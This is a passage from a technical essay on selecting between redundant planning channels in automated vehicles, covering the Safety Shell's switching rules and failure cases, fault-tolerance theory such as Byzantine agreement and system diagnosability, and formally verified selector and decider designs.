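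Suppose channel 2 detects a ghost in the lane ahead. Channel 1 correctly detects an empty lane and plans to drive straight on, but that plan fails in channel 2's world model. Channel 2 plans a way around the ghost, and if the road really is free, this detour passes in both world models. So once channel 1's deadline falls to 1.5 seconds, the danger rule gives control to channel 2, even though it is wrong. Adding more channels that detect the empty lane would not change this. When channels disagree about an obstacle, the rule tends to favour the one that reports it, whether or not the obstacle exists.

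The result may be harmless if that channel can drive around the ghost, and in the simulated ghost tests the Safety Shell always completed the journey. However, the later *Evaluation of the Safety Shell Architecture for Automated Driving* (2024) describes the earlier simulations as limited and deterministic. A short consideration time helps only partly. It delays the ghost-prone channel's turn to drive, but the other channels' plans still fail when checked against that channel's world model. If the time is shorter than 0.4 seconds, the emergency rule acts first and the car brakes hard unnecessarily.

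Over-cautious world models are a practical problem. In *Online Automotive Hazardous Scenario Identification*, Hanselaar, Venkatesha Prasad and Silvas (2025) ran cross-channel analysis on two neural-network driving programs, LAV and Transfuser, in the simulator CARLA. The operator judged 48 per cent of the identified hazards unrealistic, and the cause was LAV's overly conservative world model. They used the analysis to find hazards rather than to test the Safety Shell's rules, so the figure is not a rate of needless switches. It does suggest how many of the alarms reaching a selector could be false when one channel's world model is over-cautious.

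It also gives some reason to doubt Selva Kumar's better-looking results. The 2025 abstract reports that the system found 87 per cent of hazardous scenarios. This matches the thesis's 104 of 119 cases with the same two programs, so the abstract and the thesis probably describe the same runs. The thesis's manual review relied on the two programs' combined world model, so some detections counted as correct may only have matched a world model that was wrong.

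LAV caused the false alarms, but ignoring it would not have solved the problem. Transfuser did not detect pedestrians, so of the two channels, only LAV could warn of a person in the road.

**Each channel rates the other's plan unsafe.** In another simulated case, channel 1 misses a pedestrian in the lane and channel 2 misses a car in the adjacent lane. Channel 1's plan hits the pedestrian in channel 2's world model, and channel 2's plan to go around the pedestrian hits the car in channel 1's. Neither plan is sufficiently safe, so the current channel keeps control until the deadline and then the car brakes. The two world models together contain the information needed for a safe path, but neither planner has all of it, and the selector can only choose among finished plans. In the simulation, the two-channel version braked, let the other car pass and then allowed channel 2 to drive around the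 pedestrian. The same emergency stop would happen on an empty road if channel 1 falsely detected a car in the adjacent lane and channel 2 falsely detected a pedestrian ahead.

If such objects persist, the vehicle might never move again. Hanselaar and colleagues recognise this and suggest weighting each object by the belief that it exists, based on comparison between channels or on a remote operator's judgement once the vehicle has stopped. Their probability formula can already include such a weight. But with a severity of at most 2 and a threshold of 0.25, an object with an existence probability below 12.5 per cent could never fail a plan by itself. This would apply to faint ghosts, but also to any real pedestrian whom one channel had only just begun to detect. And if the belief depended on how many channels report an object, this would reintroduce a form of voting.

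**A faulty channel that gains control.** Suppose a memory error fills channel 3's world model with objects wherever the other channels plan to drive, so their plans all fail. If channel 3's own plan passes in every world model, the danger rule gives it control when the current channel's deadline falls to 1.0 second. Channel 3 can then do only limited damage, because its plan fails as soon as it leads into something another channel has detected. It could slow the car down or take the wrong road, but it could cause a predictable collision only with something every other channel had missed or misjudged.

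If the error makes channel 3's own plan fail as well, no channel qualifies and the car brakes hard. One corrupted world model can thus stop a vehicle no matter how many of its other channels are sound. Cross-checking should reveal failures such as a bit flip that produces a dangerous trajectory, as Hanselaar and colleagues expect. A corrupted world model is harder to trace because it makes the other channels' plans look dangerous. The published rules have no step for excluding a world model from the tests, so the conventional fault monitors have to do this. Hanselaar and colleagues say the Safety Shell does not replace those monitors.

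### What a switch costs

Frequent switches make the ride uncomfortable and the vehicle harder for other road users to predict. A switch also takes time to have an effect, because brakes and steering respond with a delay. The 0.4-second limit in the emergency rule allows for that delay, and Hanselaar and colleagues suggest 0.1 to 0.3 seconds as a general range.

Two rules protect against oscillation, or repeated switching back and forth. First, a switch made purely on preference must come at least two seconds after the previous switch. Second, there is a gap between the conditions for leaving a channel and returning to it. Channel 1 loses control to channel 2 when its last safe intervention time falls to 1.5 seconds, but it needs at least 1.9 seconds to regain it. Without the gap, a value hovering around 1.5 could cause a switch at almost every step.

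For the same reason, every consideration time must be shorter than the 1.9-second threshold. Suppose channel 1's consideration time were 2.3 seconds, and channel 2 had just taken over with a last safe intervention time of 2.0 seconds, which is sufficiently safe. The danger rule could return control to channel 1 as soon as its plan looked safe again, because 2.3 is more than 2.0, and the two-second minimum would not apply.

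Control can still oscillate between channels in two ways. If a preferred channel keeps losing and regaining sight of the same cyclist, it can repeatedly lose control on safety grounds and regain it on preference two seconds later. Faster oscillation can occur if two channels' plans fail alternately, perhaps because each world model contains a false object that appears and disappears. The minimum interval doesn't apply to the danger rule, so control could then change every tenth of a second. Applying an interval to that rule too would keep the car on a dangerous plan until the interval ended.

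A switch can also interrupt a manoeuvre. For example, suppose channel 2 has taken over and is pulling out around a parked van. Two seconds after the switch, channel 1 has a safe plan to stay in the lane and stop behind the van. Channel 1 ranks higher, so the preference rule gives it control while the car is halfway across the line. Its plan has passed the tests from the car's current position, so the switch need not cause a collision, but the driver behind sees the car pull out and then turn back. The rules do not record that a manoeuvre is under way. If the channels reported when their manoeuvres begin and end, a designer could block preference switches until the manoeuvre is finished.

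The published rules do not address a subtler problem with waiting channels. Many planners build each new plan on their previous one. While another channel drives, the car does not follow the waiting planner's plans, so its planned position can drift away from its real one. In the pedestrian scene, C plans to move two metres to the side. If B takes over and brakes in the lane, then after one second the car is more than half a metre from its position in C's previous plan. If C continues from that planned position, the steering jumps when C takes control.

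Controllers can drift in a similar way. Many add up past errors to remove a persistent one. If their commands have no effect because another controller is in charge, the sum keeps growing and causes a lurch at handover, a problem called windup. The Safety Shell avoids some of it by having all channels share the low-level controllers. For the planners, the usual remedy would be to restart each waiting channel's plan from the car's measured position and speed at every cycle. The selector can then reject any plan whose first point does not match those measurements. Even so, a waiting channel may have to start from a situation it would not have created. For instance, the slower third channel in the simulations must begin by braking if it takes over at 90 km/h.

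### Is the preferred channel a primary?

With the settings used in the simulations, channel 1 starts the journey, drives whenever its plan is safe enough, and regains control once two seconds have passed and its plan is safe again. Engineers designated it in advance by giving it the longest consideration time. Its driving role is very close to that of a primary, although it can lose control without having a fault.

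Channel 1 has no privilege when plans are checked. Its plan can fail against channel 3's world model, and vice versa. In a doer/checker design, only the checker can reject the other's plan. A Safety Shell with a fixed ranking could reasonably be described as having a primary channel for driving, with all channels equal in checking plans.

Equal consideration times would remove the ranking. The preference rule requires a strictly longer time, so it would never apply, and the channel already driving would continue until its plan became dangerous. If two other channels were safe at that point, they would tie under the danger rule. The published formulas include no tie-breaker, and the simplest one, choosing the lowest-numbered channel, would bring back a small preference.

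If preferences depend on the type of road, as in Daruma, one channel could lead on the motorway and another in town. The car would still have a primary at any moment, but the primary could change during the journey.

The performance record is meant to keep the engineers' initial ranking from becoming permanent. It shortens a channel's consideration time when the channel's recent plans have looked unsafe. The selector also keeps this record for waiting channels, so a channel can improve its standing without driving. Hanselaar and colleagues expect the record to make the selector converge on the best channels. Their simulations left the record switched off, so they provide no evidence for this, and the formula gives some reasons to doubt it.

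A ghost in one world model can quickly spoil another channel's record. With ρ at 0.1, three counts reduce channel 1's consideration time from 1.8 to about 1.4 seconds, below channel 2's 1.5. If every 0.1-second step counts as an occasion, as the formula suggests, a ghost that lasts 0.3 seconds in channel 2's world model is enough to reverse the ranking. The preference rule can then give control to channel 2, the source of the false alarm, whose own record stays clean because its plan goes around the ghost. A much smaller ρ would slow this down, but a persistent ghost would eventually have the same effect. Cautious channels also get better records, since a channel that drives slowly will produce fewer risky plans than one that keeps up with traffic.

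The consideration time also determines both a channel's rank and how early it may take over, so lowering a channel's rank delays its interventions. If all three channels collect five counts in dense traffic, still with ρ = 0.1, their times fall to 1.2, 1.0 and 0.7 seconds. The ranking is unchanged, but every handover comes later and requires harder braking, just when the selector is finding the most dangers. Using separate numbers for rank and timing would avoid this.

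A strong preference for one channel keeps switching rare, which makes the ride more comfortable. It also means the other channels spend most of their time on the road planning without driving. They take control mainly when the preferred channel's plan has become dangerous, often with less than two seconds to spare, so their driving is tested mostly in difficult conditions.

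## What agreement and disagreement can prove

The Safety Shell's rules act on the results of checking each channel's plan against the other channels' world models. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have studied how much a group of unreliable units can establish by checking one another, and they have proved exact limits. The proofs' assumptions fit identical computers better than AI driving systems, but the proofs show which conclusions no selector can reach.

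### Two channels

Suppose two channels each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a pedestrian at the kerb. If the answers differ, exactly one is wrong, but the answers alone do not show which. If they match, both are right or both are wrong. Different plans are harder to interpret because both may be safe or both may be dangerous.

Hanselaar and colleagues call diversity between channels necessary but not sufficient for detecting a functional insufficiency while driving. Anything that both channels overlook goes undetected.

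If two channels give different answers at 4 per cent of kerbs over many journeys, their error rates must add up to at least 4 per cent, so at least one channel is wrong at 2 per cent of kerbs or more. Agreement does not put an upper limit on error rates, because two channels that agree at every kerb could, in principle, both be wrong at every kerb.

Agreement is evidence that the channels are right, but its strength depends on how often they fail together. If each channel errs at 1 per cent of kerbs and the errors are independent, both are wrong at one kerb in 10,000. If they share one error in ten, both are wrong at roughly one kerb in 1,000. The selector receives the same matching answers in both cases, so it can't use them to determine how reliable they are.

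### Majorities and conflicting messages

A third channel makes a majority possible. If at most f channels are faulty, 2f + 1 channels are enough to mask their errors, because the identical outputs of at least f + 1 sound channels outnumber the wrong ones. Three channels can therefore mask one fault, and five can mask two. With only 2f channels, the faulty half could produce matching wrong outputs and tie the vote.

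This bound assumes that fault-free units always produce the same output, that the voter works, and that no more than f units fail. Voting can't show whether the last assumption holds. The voter receives the same outputs whether two of three units miss a pedestrian or the third detects one that isn't there.

How often a majority is wrong depends on how often the channels make the same error. Suppose each of three channels misses 1 per cent of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, at least two channels miss the same pedestrian about 0.03 per cent of the time. If all three share one miss in ten, the figure rises to about 0.12 per cent, and adding more channels with the same weakness can't bring it below 0.1 per cent. Experiments with diverse programs have found such shared errors, and wrong majorities have occurred in airliners.

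A higher bound applies when a faulty unit can send different messages to different recipients. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes the units as generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. Every loyal lieutenant must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. With f traitors, this requires at least 3f + 1 generals.

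In a car, the problem can arise if engineers duplicate the selector so that one broken computer doesn't disable it. Suppose a channel sends its plan to two selector copies, which then exchange the messages they received. Copy 1 receives "brake" from the channel, but copy 2 reports that it received "steer". Either the channel sent conflicting messages or copy 2 is misreporting. If copy 2 is faulty, copy 1 must follow the channel and brake. Copy 1 can't tell the two cases apart, so it must brake in both. By the same reasoning, copy 2 must steer if it received "steer". So if the channel is the faulty unit, one working copy brakes while the other steers.

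A third selector copy solves this for one faulty unit. Each copy passes on what it received, and all of them take the majority. The method requires that messages arrive unaltered, recipients know who sent them, and missing messages can be detected. Signatures that faulty units can't forge remove the 3f + 1 requirement. Without them, the requirement applies even to approximate agreement. Lamport and colleagues prove that agreeing on a time of attack to within ten minutes needs as many loyal generals as agreeing exactly.

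Satisfying both conditions does not make the agreed plan a good one. A channel can miss a pedestrian, send the same dangerous plan to every selector copy, and still satisfy them. Lamport and colleagues also want to prevent a few traitors from causing a bad plan, but they leave "bad" undefined because it is hard to formalise. They argue that traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and that neither option could then be called bad. That argument does not carry over to driving, because when the channels are evenly split over whether someone is in the road, one of the options may kill that person.

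### Channels that test one another

Another classical model is closer to the cross-channel tests. *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966) describes a system of n units that test one another. Each test result is 0 if the tested unit passed and 1 if it failed. A sound tester always gives the correct result, but a faulty tester may give either.

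When at most t of n units are faulty, the units' tests of one another can always identify every faulty unit only if n is at least 2t + 1 and at least t other units test each unit. For three channels and at most one fault, three tests are enough if each channel tests the next in a ring.

| Faulty channel | A tests B | B tests C | C tests A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
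| B | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

No set of results fits more than one row, so the selector can identify any single faulty channel.

If A and B are both faulty, C correctly fails A, but the other two results can be anything. If A passes B and B fails C, the results are 0, 1, 1, which can also occur when only C is faulty. A selector that assumes at most one fault would therefore reject C, the only sound channel. Extra tests do not help, because even if every channel tests both others, A and B may pass each other and fail C, while C fails both of them. A faulty C and two sound channels could produce the same results.

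Preparata and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that identifying t faulty units for certain takes at least 2t + 1 units. They divide a system of 2t units into two halves and show that the results can be the same whichever half is faulty. Identifying two faulty channels for certain therefore takes at least five channels.

A slower procedure finds at least one faulty unit at a time, so that someone can replace it and test again. For five units and two faults, a ring of five tests is enough, whereas finding both faults at once takes ten. But the procedure still needs five units, and nobody can replace a channel during a manoeuvre.

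Finding one sound channel is subject to the same bound as identifying all the faulty ones. In the example with two faults, either C is sound or A and B are, so no channel is sound in both cases.

But the selector doesn't need to know which channel is sound if it has a plan that is safe either way. In the earlier pedestrian scene, the selector can't determine whether A has missed a person or B and C have both mistaken a shadow for one. B's plan to brake still passes in all three world models, so the car can follow it. This option, which the diagnosis model lacks, can make a selector useful even when it can't identify the faulty channel.

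The model's assumption about fault-free testers also fits driving badly. In *On diagnosability of large multiprocessor networks*, Ahlswede and Aydinian summarise it as fault-free processors correctly identifying the status of the processors they test. A cross-channel test judges only one plan in one scene. Channel A may miss a pedestrian and still pass because its route turns away from her. It may then detect the next pedestrian, so results from different moments can't be combined as if the channel had been faulty throughout.

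Real channels, however, may be less troublesome than the worst case in the proofs. A faulty tester in the model can give any result, but a channel whose only fault is missing objects will pass too many plans and never wrongly fail one. If engineers knew that this was a channel's only fault, the selector could rely on every fail result from it. This does not hold for channels that also produce ghosts, like some of those described earlier.

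### When correct channels differ

Even copies of the same program can produce different outputs when nothing is broken, a problem called replica indeterminism. Two computers may read a camera a few milliseconds apart, process messages in a different order, or round numbers differently. The differences usually start small but can grow when the programs make a decision.

*The Consistent Comparison Problem in N-Version Software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) analyses how small differences in calculation can lead independently written programs to different decisions. Suppose a car is waiting to turn across traffic, and each of its two channels will pull out if the gap is at least six seconds. One calculates 6.01 seconds and the other 5.99. Both calculations may be accurate enough, but one channel plans to go and the other to wait.

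Adding a tolerance only moves the threshold at which two channels with nearly equal values disagree. If both accept gaps down to 5.9 seconds, they can still disagree when one calculates 5.91 and the other 5.89. The channels could agree on one value for the gap before deciding, but then an error in that value would affect both. Channels with different internal designs may not calculate a comparable quantity.

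AI planners can also differ for reasons other than rounding. If an obstacle is in the middle of a wide lane, for example, one planner may pass it on the left and another on the right. Averaging these two safe plans would steer the car into the obstacle.

The median, which Lamport and colleagues mention as an alternative to a majority, works only for values that can be ordered, and trajectories have no natural order. Suppose two channels plan to swerve around an obstacle at full speed, one to each side, and a third plans to brake to a stop in the middle of the lane. The median sideways position is the middle of the lane, and the median speed is full speed. A car that combined the two medians would hit the obstacle at full speed, although all three channels had planned to avoid it.

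The voting bounds are therefore easier to apply to a narrow question, such as whether an object occupies a certain spot, than to whole plans.

### Error rates without ground truth

A selector that can't resolve one disagreement might still be able to estimate from thousands of them how often each channel is wrong. Dawid and Skene addressed this kind of problem in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), with the example of several doctors assessing the same patients when nobody knows the true answers. Their method starts with a guess at the true answers and calculates each doctor's error rates from it. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

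For yes-or-no questions and three channels, a direct calculation is possible. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell describe one in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014). Let e_i be the error rate of channel i and a_ij the share of cases in which channels i and j agree. If errors are independent, then

a_ij = (1 − e_i)(1 − e_j) + e_i e_j

because two channels agree when both are right or both are wrong. This is the same as

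2a_ij − 1 = (1 − 2e_i)(1 − 2e_j)

Three channels provide three such equations, and combining them gives

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

For example, suppose channels 1 and 2 agree 93.2 per cent of the time, channels 1 and 3 88.4 per cent, and channels 2 and 3 86 per cent. Error rates of 2, 5 and 10 per cent for channels 1, 2 and 3 fit these figures, but so do rates of 98, 95 and 90 per cent, so the method also has to assume that the channels are usually right. Two channels give only one equation for two unknowns, so there is no unique solution.

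The result depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose all three channels are wrong together in 3 per cent of cases and have independent error rates of 2, 5 and 10 per cent in the rest. Their true error rates are then 4.9, 7.9 and 12.7 per cent, but the formula gives 1.9, 4.8 and 9.7 per cent. It misses almost all the shared errors because it cannot distinguish three matching wrong answers from three matching right ones.

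Later methods allow some dependence between errors but replace the assumption of full independence with other assumptions. Platanios and colleagues also look for the error rates that fit the observed agreement with as little dependence as possible. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2016), by Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, lets classifiers within a group share errors but assumes that different groups err independently. A car with three channels has few such groups. To find out how often all its channels fail together, engineers need outside information, such as test drives with labelled objects.

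Even with good estimates of the channels' error rates, the selector would still have to choose between them. Suppose the three channels' errors are independent, at rates of 2, 5 and 10 per cent, and each channel misses pedestrians as often as it reports ones who aren't there. Channel 1 reports an empty kerb and the other two report a pedestrian. If pedestrians stand at half of all kerbs, a pedestrian is about 3.5 times as likely as an empty kerb. If they stand at only one kerb in a hundred, the probability of a pedestrian falls to about 3.4 per cent. Channel 1 is then probably right, but a 3.4 per cent chance of hitting someone is far too high for the car to keep going.

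### Rerunning the computation

If two copies of the same program disagree, a third run can break the tie. Stoffel tested this with lane-detection software in the Karlsruhe dissertation *On-Demand Triple Modular Redundancy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Two computers process the same input and convert their results into hashes, short codes that almost certainly differ if any bit of the results differs. The software publishes a result only if the hashes match.

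After a mismatch, a paused copy of the program on a spare computer starts up, fetches the stored input that led to the mismatch and processes it again. If two of the three hashes match, the computer that produced the other hash is the faulty one. The spare then takes over from the faulty copy until that copy has restarted. One spare can stand by for many programs, so Stoffel calculates that a driving system spread over ten computers would need 21 computers, compared with 30 if every program ran three times continuously.

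Stoffel ran the lane-detection software on a test bench and in one truck. Each test processed 1,000 samples, with one hash altered to simulate a fault. The system identified the faulty copy and kept working. He ran each test only once, and notes that the numbers are too small for firm statistical conclusions.

The slowest recovery took 3.2 seconds, during which a truck travelling at 80 km/h covers 71 metres. Gentle braking would shorten the distance to 55.8 metres, but the truck still could not respond to a bend or an unexpected obstacle. Much of the delay came from activating the spare program and preparing its neural network, so better software could reduce it. Stoffel also suggests having a simpler safety processor follow the last valid trajectory in the meantime. In the pedestrian scene, the car reaches her in two seconds. If the program had failed to detect her before the fault, following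 that trajectory would hit her.

A faster rerun would not reveal a functional insufficiency either. The same program given the same image will normally miss the same pedestrian on all three computers, so the three hashes will match. Stoffel's design is for random hardware faults, and it works only with software that doesn't depend on its own earlier results, which excludes many programs that track moving objects. Hanselaar and colleagues cite an analysis of road tests that attributed 14 per cent of human takeovers to faults and 69 per cent to functional insufficiencies, so reruns address the smaller group.

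Identical software can still produce different results. In the truck, Stoffel gave each copy of the software its own camera, mounted the two cameras 2.5 centimetres apart, and cropped the images to the area both could see. The images still differed, and the two computers' timers were slightly out of step. A hash comparison treats even a harmless difference in the last digit as a fault.

A selector among diverse channels could rerun channel A's computation on a spare computer to check for a broken processor. If the output is the same, a broken processor is an unlikely reason for A's disagreement with B and C, and restarting A's computer probably won't help. The rerun still doesn't show which channel is right about the pedestrian.

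### Choosing the most cautious plan

The selector can also break a tie by choosing the plan that does the least harm if the worst report is true. In the pedestrian scene this means braking, which delays the car by a few seconds if the kerb is empty and may save a life if it isn't. This rule works without a majority or an estimate of error rates, but only if one plan is more cautious whichever world model is right.

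Often no plan meets that condition. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 15 metres apart, and the rear driver needs one second to react. Both cars can brake at up to 8 m/s². If the front car brakes fully for a reported pedestrian, it stops after 25 metres. The rear car needs 45 metres but has only 40, so it hits the front car. If the front car brakes at 3.5 m/s² instead, it stops after 57 metres and the rear car has enough room. Full braking is the cautious choice only if the pedestrian is real and too close for gentler braking.

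Slowing down can also be dangerous even when no one is close behind. A car overtaking on a country road may be safest finishing the manoeuvre, and one that has already entered a junction may need to clear it. A channel that doesn't detect the oncoming or crossing traffic would rate stopping as harmless.

A rule that always favours caution gives the most influence to the channel with the most ghosts, as the Safety Shell's tests do. A milder version is the design mentioned earlier, which lets the planner use only the space that two perception systems both report as free. Hanselaar and colleagues expect this design to make driving more conservative, but also to prevent many ghosts from triggering the fallback, because the planner can drive around them.

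### Waiting for later sensor data

Disagreements sometimes disappear as the car gets closer. A distant shape covers more pixels, a pedestrian may step out from behind a parked car, and a reflection may vanish. The Safety Shell allows time for this by leaving a channel in control until its deadline is near.

How much waiting helps depends on why the channel was wrong. If it has a 30 per cent chance of missing a pedestrian in each image, independently, the chance of missing her in five images in a row is 0.24 per cent. If it misses her because her coat matches the wall behind her, five images may be no better than one. Agreement over time therefore has the same weakness as agreement between channels, because one cause can produce every answer.

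Later data can also help settle old disagreements. If another car drives straight through the spot where one channel reported an obstacle, the report was probably false. The selector could use such cases to correct the channels' records, although it still relies on the channels to detect the other car. A missed object is harder to discover this way, because the vehicle may pass it without any channel detecting it.

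Waiting is safe only while the car can still avoid every reported danger. In the pedestrian scene, the car must start braking fully within about 1.1 seconds. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² from the start, that deadline moves to about 1.7 seconds. At ten evaluations a second, the extra time allows about six more checks of the kerb, and if the pedestrian turns out to be a shadow, the car has lost only a little speed. However, the Safety Shell can choose this gentle braking only if one of the channels has planned it.

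## Building and verifying the selector itself

Every trajectory passes through the selector on its way to the brakes and steering, so a defect there can cancel the benefit of having several channels. If the selector crashes, the vehicle receives no commands even though three working channels are still planning. If the selector keeps forwarding a dangerous plan, no later component blocks that plan. Engineers call such a part a single point of failure, and they respond by duplicating the selector's hardware and keeping its software small enough to check completely. Both become harder as the selector's decisions become more complex.

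### How strict the requirements are

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. The QM (quality management) rating is below A and requires only sound ordinary development.

*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2021) applies these levels to a BMW system with two channels, one of which drives by default. The switching logic must activate a working fallback within 200 milliseconds of a failure, during which a car at 20 m/s travels four metres. This goal is rated ASIL D. Preventing a collision once the fallback is driving is rated only ASIL B, because the car must slow down after the switch. The switching logic must therefore meet a higher standard than the fallback itself.

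The BMW design spreads selection across the control units instead of using a central selector. Each unit runs a small state machine that is initialising, ready, active or passive. If one unit fails or stops sending messages, the others deactivate its channel and activate the fallback. This keeps a single broken computer from controlling the whole decision, but the units have to reach the same decision even when messages are missing. Schmid and colleagues examined this logic with a model checker, a program that explores the states a model can reach and looks for one that violates a requirement. They report that it found failures other safety analyses would have overlooked. They limited the combinations of failures and the depth of the search to keep the calculation feasible.

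### Complex channels and a simple decider

A family of patents from the Austrian company TTTech Auto gives the decision to a single component and tries to make that component trustworthy. In *Fault-tolerant method and device for controlling an autonomous technical system*, Poledna, Niedrist and colleagues (2019) divide the software into complex software, which handles image recognition, world modelling and trajectory planning, and simple software. They assume that testing can bring complex software to ASIL B but not to ASIL D, and that simple software can reach ASIL D because engineers can verify it formally or test it comprehensively. So the complex software runs in several different versions on separate computers, and a simple program, the decider, runs on fault-tolerant hardware.

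The patent expresses these levels as failure rates per hour for both hardware and software. This is questionable for software, because ISO 26262 sets such targets for random hardware failures and relies on rigorous development to control software defects.

In the pedestrian scene, a shared fault-tolerant clock would trigger the sensors of all three channels at the same moment. Each channel would build its world model and plan on its own computer, which forms a fault containment unit, meaning that the immediate effects of a breakdown stay inside it. Each channel would send the decider several trajectories, rated for safety and for progress towards the destination. The decider would pick one that at least two channels propose and rate well, convert it into target values for steering, braking and speed, and send these to the actuators.

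Sending several proposals eases a problem from the previous section, where two sound planners passed the same obstacle on different sides. A channel that ranks the left first can also list the right as acceptable. Poledna and colleagues want the decider, rather than the complex software, to make every such choice between correct but incompatible options. If channels B and C each offer both braking and steering around the pedestrian, two channels have proposed each manoeuvre, and the car can continue. The comparing voter described at the start received only one plan from each channel, so it had to stop the car.

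The decider is still a voter, so two channels that both miss a pedestrian can outvote the third. Different planners will hardly ever produce identical trajectories, so the decider also needs a rule for when two trajectories count as the same, and the patent doesn't give one.

When the channels' proposals don't match, the car needs another plan. In one version, the third channel only ever plans a way to a safe state, such as parking at the roadside, and the decider falls back on that plan. Another version has three channels for the journey and a fourth for the safe state.

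### When the selector's hardware fails

A single computer may not be reliable enough for the decider. The patent puts permanent failures of automotive chips at fewer than 100 per billion hours, which does not guarantee meeting the ASIL D target of fewer than ten. Poledna and colleagues offer two ways to meet the target. In the first, three computers run the decider in parallel, and the actuator controller takes a bit-by-bit, two-out-of-three vote on their commands. In the second, two self-checking units run the decider, and the actuator controller accepts the output of either. A typical self-checking unit runs the program on two processors and shuts off its output if their results differ.

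| What goes wrong | Three computers with a vote | Two self-checking units |
|---|---|---|
| One sends a wrong command | the other two outvote it | it detects the error and goes silent, and the other takes over |
| One stops | the other two still match | the other takes over |
| A second one then fails | no two commands match | no command arrives |
| The decider program has a bug | all three send the same wrong command | both send the same wrong command |

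As the bottom row shows, copying the hardware gives no protection against a mistake in the program. The design therefore depends on engineers finding every serious mistake beforehand, which is why the software has to be simple.

Bit-by-bit voting can work here because all copies of the decider run the same deterministic program. It would be useless for comparing diverse channels. The copies also need identical inputs, because otherwise three healthy computers can send three different commands. They must therefore first agree on what each channel sent, as in the Byzantine generals problem.

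Voting also leaves the final decision to the actuator controller, which must not become the next single point of failure. A car with two braking systems and two steering motors can have a separate controller for each, so a broken controller disables only one of them. BMW's system duplicates braking and steering this way but has only one drive unit, because the car can lose propulsion safely.

Kopetz later proposed an architecture with a primary, a fallback, a monitor that checks both, and a decision system. According to TrustMotion's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4*, an article by Wilfried Steiner of TTTech, the primary, fallback and monitor may fail in any way and send any messages. The decision system consists of two units whose failure behaviour is restricted, for example by running two processors in lockstep. Each unit forwards a trajectory that the monitor has approved, and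 the actuators select one output per cycle. Steiner reports that TTTech explored all possible failure scenarios with a model checker and showed the architecture to be safe. The article is a supplier's account of its own product area, and it doesn't describe the model or the properties behind the claim.

### How small the selector really is

A selector that reads only health signals can be very small. With three channels, each healthy or not, and one of them driving, there are 24 situations. Engineers can write the correct response to each on a single page and test them all. However, this selector can't detect functional insufficiencies such as channel A's missed pedestrian.

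If the Safety Shell's arbiter uses three world models of 30 objects each and looks five seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds, its nine cross-channel tests require 13,500 comparisons of positions per cycle, before it tries out any escape trajectories. A modern processor can manage this easily, but the arbiter is hard to verify because positions, speeds and probabilities vary continuously and no one can list all the cases. For example, a wrong formula for the width of a turning lorry might show up only at certain angles.

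Hanselaar and colleagues also place a fallback planner inside the arbiter, where it has more information than any one channel because it generates an escape trajectory from the world models of all channels. But if the arbiter's computer fails and has no duplicate, the car loses both the escape trajectory and the ability to choose between channels. In the 2019 patent, a separate computer produces the safe-state plan, which survives a failure in any of the other channels but still has to pass through the decider.

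The patents use the word "simple" broadly. In a companion patent with the same main title, *Fault-tolerant method and device for controlling an autonomous technical system*, Poledna, Niedrist and colleagues (2020) merge the three world models into one before planning begins and assign the merging to the simple software. Merging requires the program to decide which objects in different lists are the same and what to do when only two channels report a pedestrian. These decisions are much of what makes selection hard. The patent's claims define simple software as software that can attain the error rate for ASIL D, so calling the merging simple assumes that the merging software can attain that rate. If the merged model omits the pedestrian, every planner that uses it will plan without accounting for her.

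Another option is to keep the selector small by calculating the risks elsewhere. Each channel could test all three plans in its own world model and send the selector only the results. The selector would apply fixed rules to a table of nine results, so engineers could verify it much more fully. The calculation would still have to be right, but a mistake in one channel's version would no longer affect the other channels' results. However, the selector couldn't tell a real collision warning from a false one sent by a broken channel, and something would still have to supply the car's escape plan.

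Aviation engineers have run into the same difficulty. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) point out that the logic for switching between functions may involve decisions under uncertainty and may itself need AI. Verifying the logic would then be at least as hard as verifying the function it guards. They are more hopeful where engineers can specify the decision logic precisely. The Safety Shell falls between these cases because its three rules are precise, but they use risk estimates that depend on predicting what other people will do.

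### Checking the response to faults

Even a selector made of very simple parts can contain errors that are hard to find by hand, as a study from NXP and Eindhoven University of Technology shows. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) models a system with a main channel, a cheaper safety channel and an emergency channel that only brakes. Monitors at several levels check the sensors, the software, the computers and one another.

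Besides normal driving, the system has four degraded modes:

- **Detour:** the safety channel has a fault, so the main channel drives to the nearest repair shop.
- **Comfort stop:** the safety channel pulls over gently, using its own sensors.
- **Safe stop:** the safety channel pulls over quickly, or stops in the lane if necessary, after cutting the power to the main driving computer.
- **Emergency stop:** the car brakes as hard as it can without using any sensors.

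The researchers described each component as a state machine in mCRL2, a language for modelling communicating processes, and checked five requirements. The system must never deadlock, meaning reach a state from which nothing further can happen. Exactly one non-faulty component must control the vehicle at any time. The other three require the system to move to a suitable lower mode whenever necessary from normal driving, from the detour and from the comfort stop.

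Each component in the published state counts has at most ten states, but together they produced over a billion states, with ten billion transitions between them. Checking the final model took several days on a powerful server, and all five requirements held.

An earlier version met every requirement when the network could hold one or two messages, but with room for three it could deadlock, which the checker took more than ten days to find. The safety controller had filled the main network with reports of a faulty sensor. The monitor on the main computer then detected that the safety controller had failed and tried to send a detour command, but the network was full. The monitor could not read the waiting reports while it was trying to send. Fu and colleagues fixed this by letting the monitor receive messages while it waited to send.

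Road tests would probably not produce that sequence. But the result for one and two messages is a reason for caution about the final proof, which covers a network that holds three messages.

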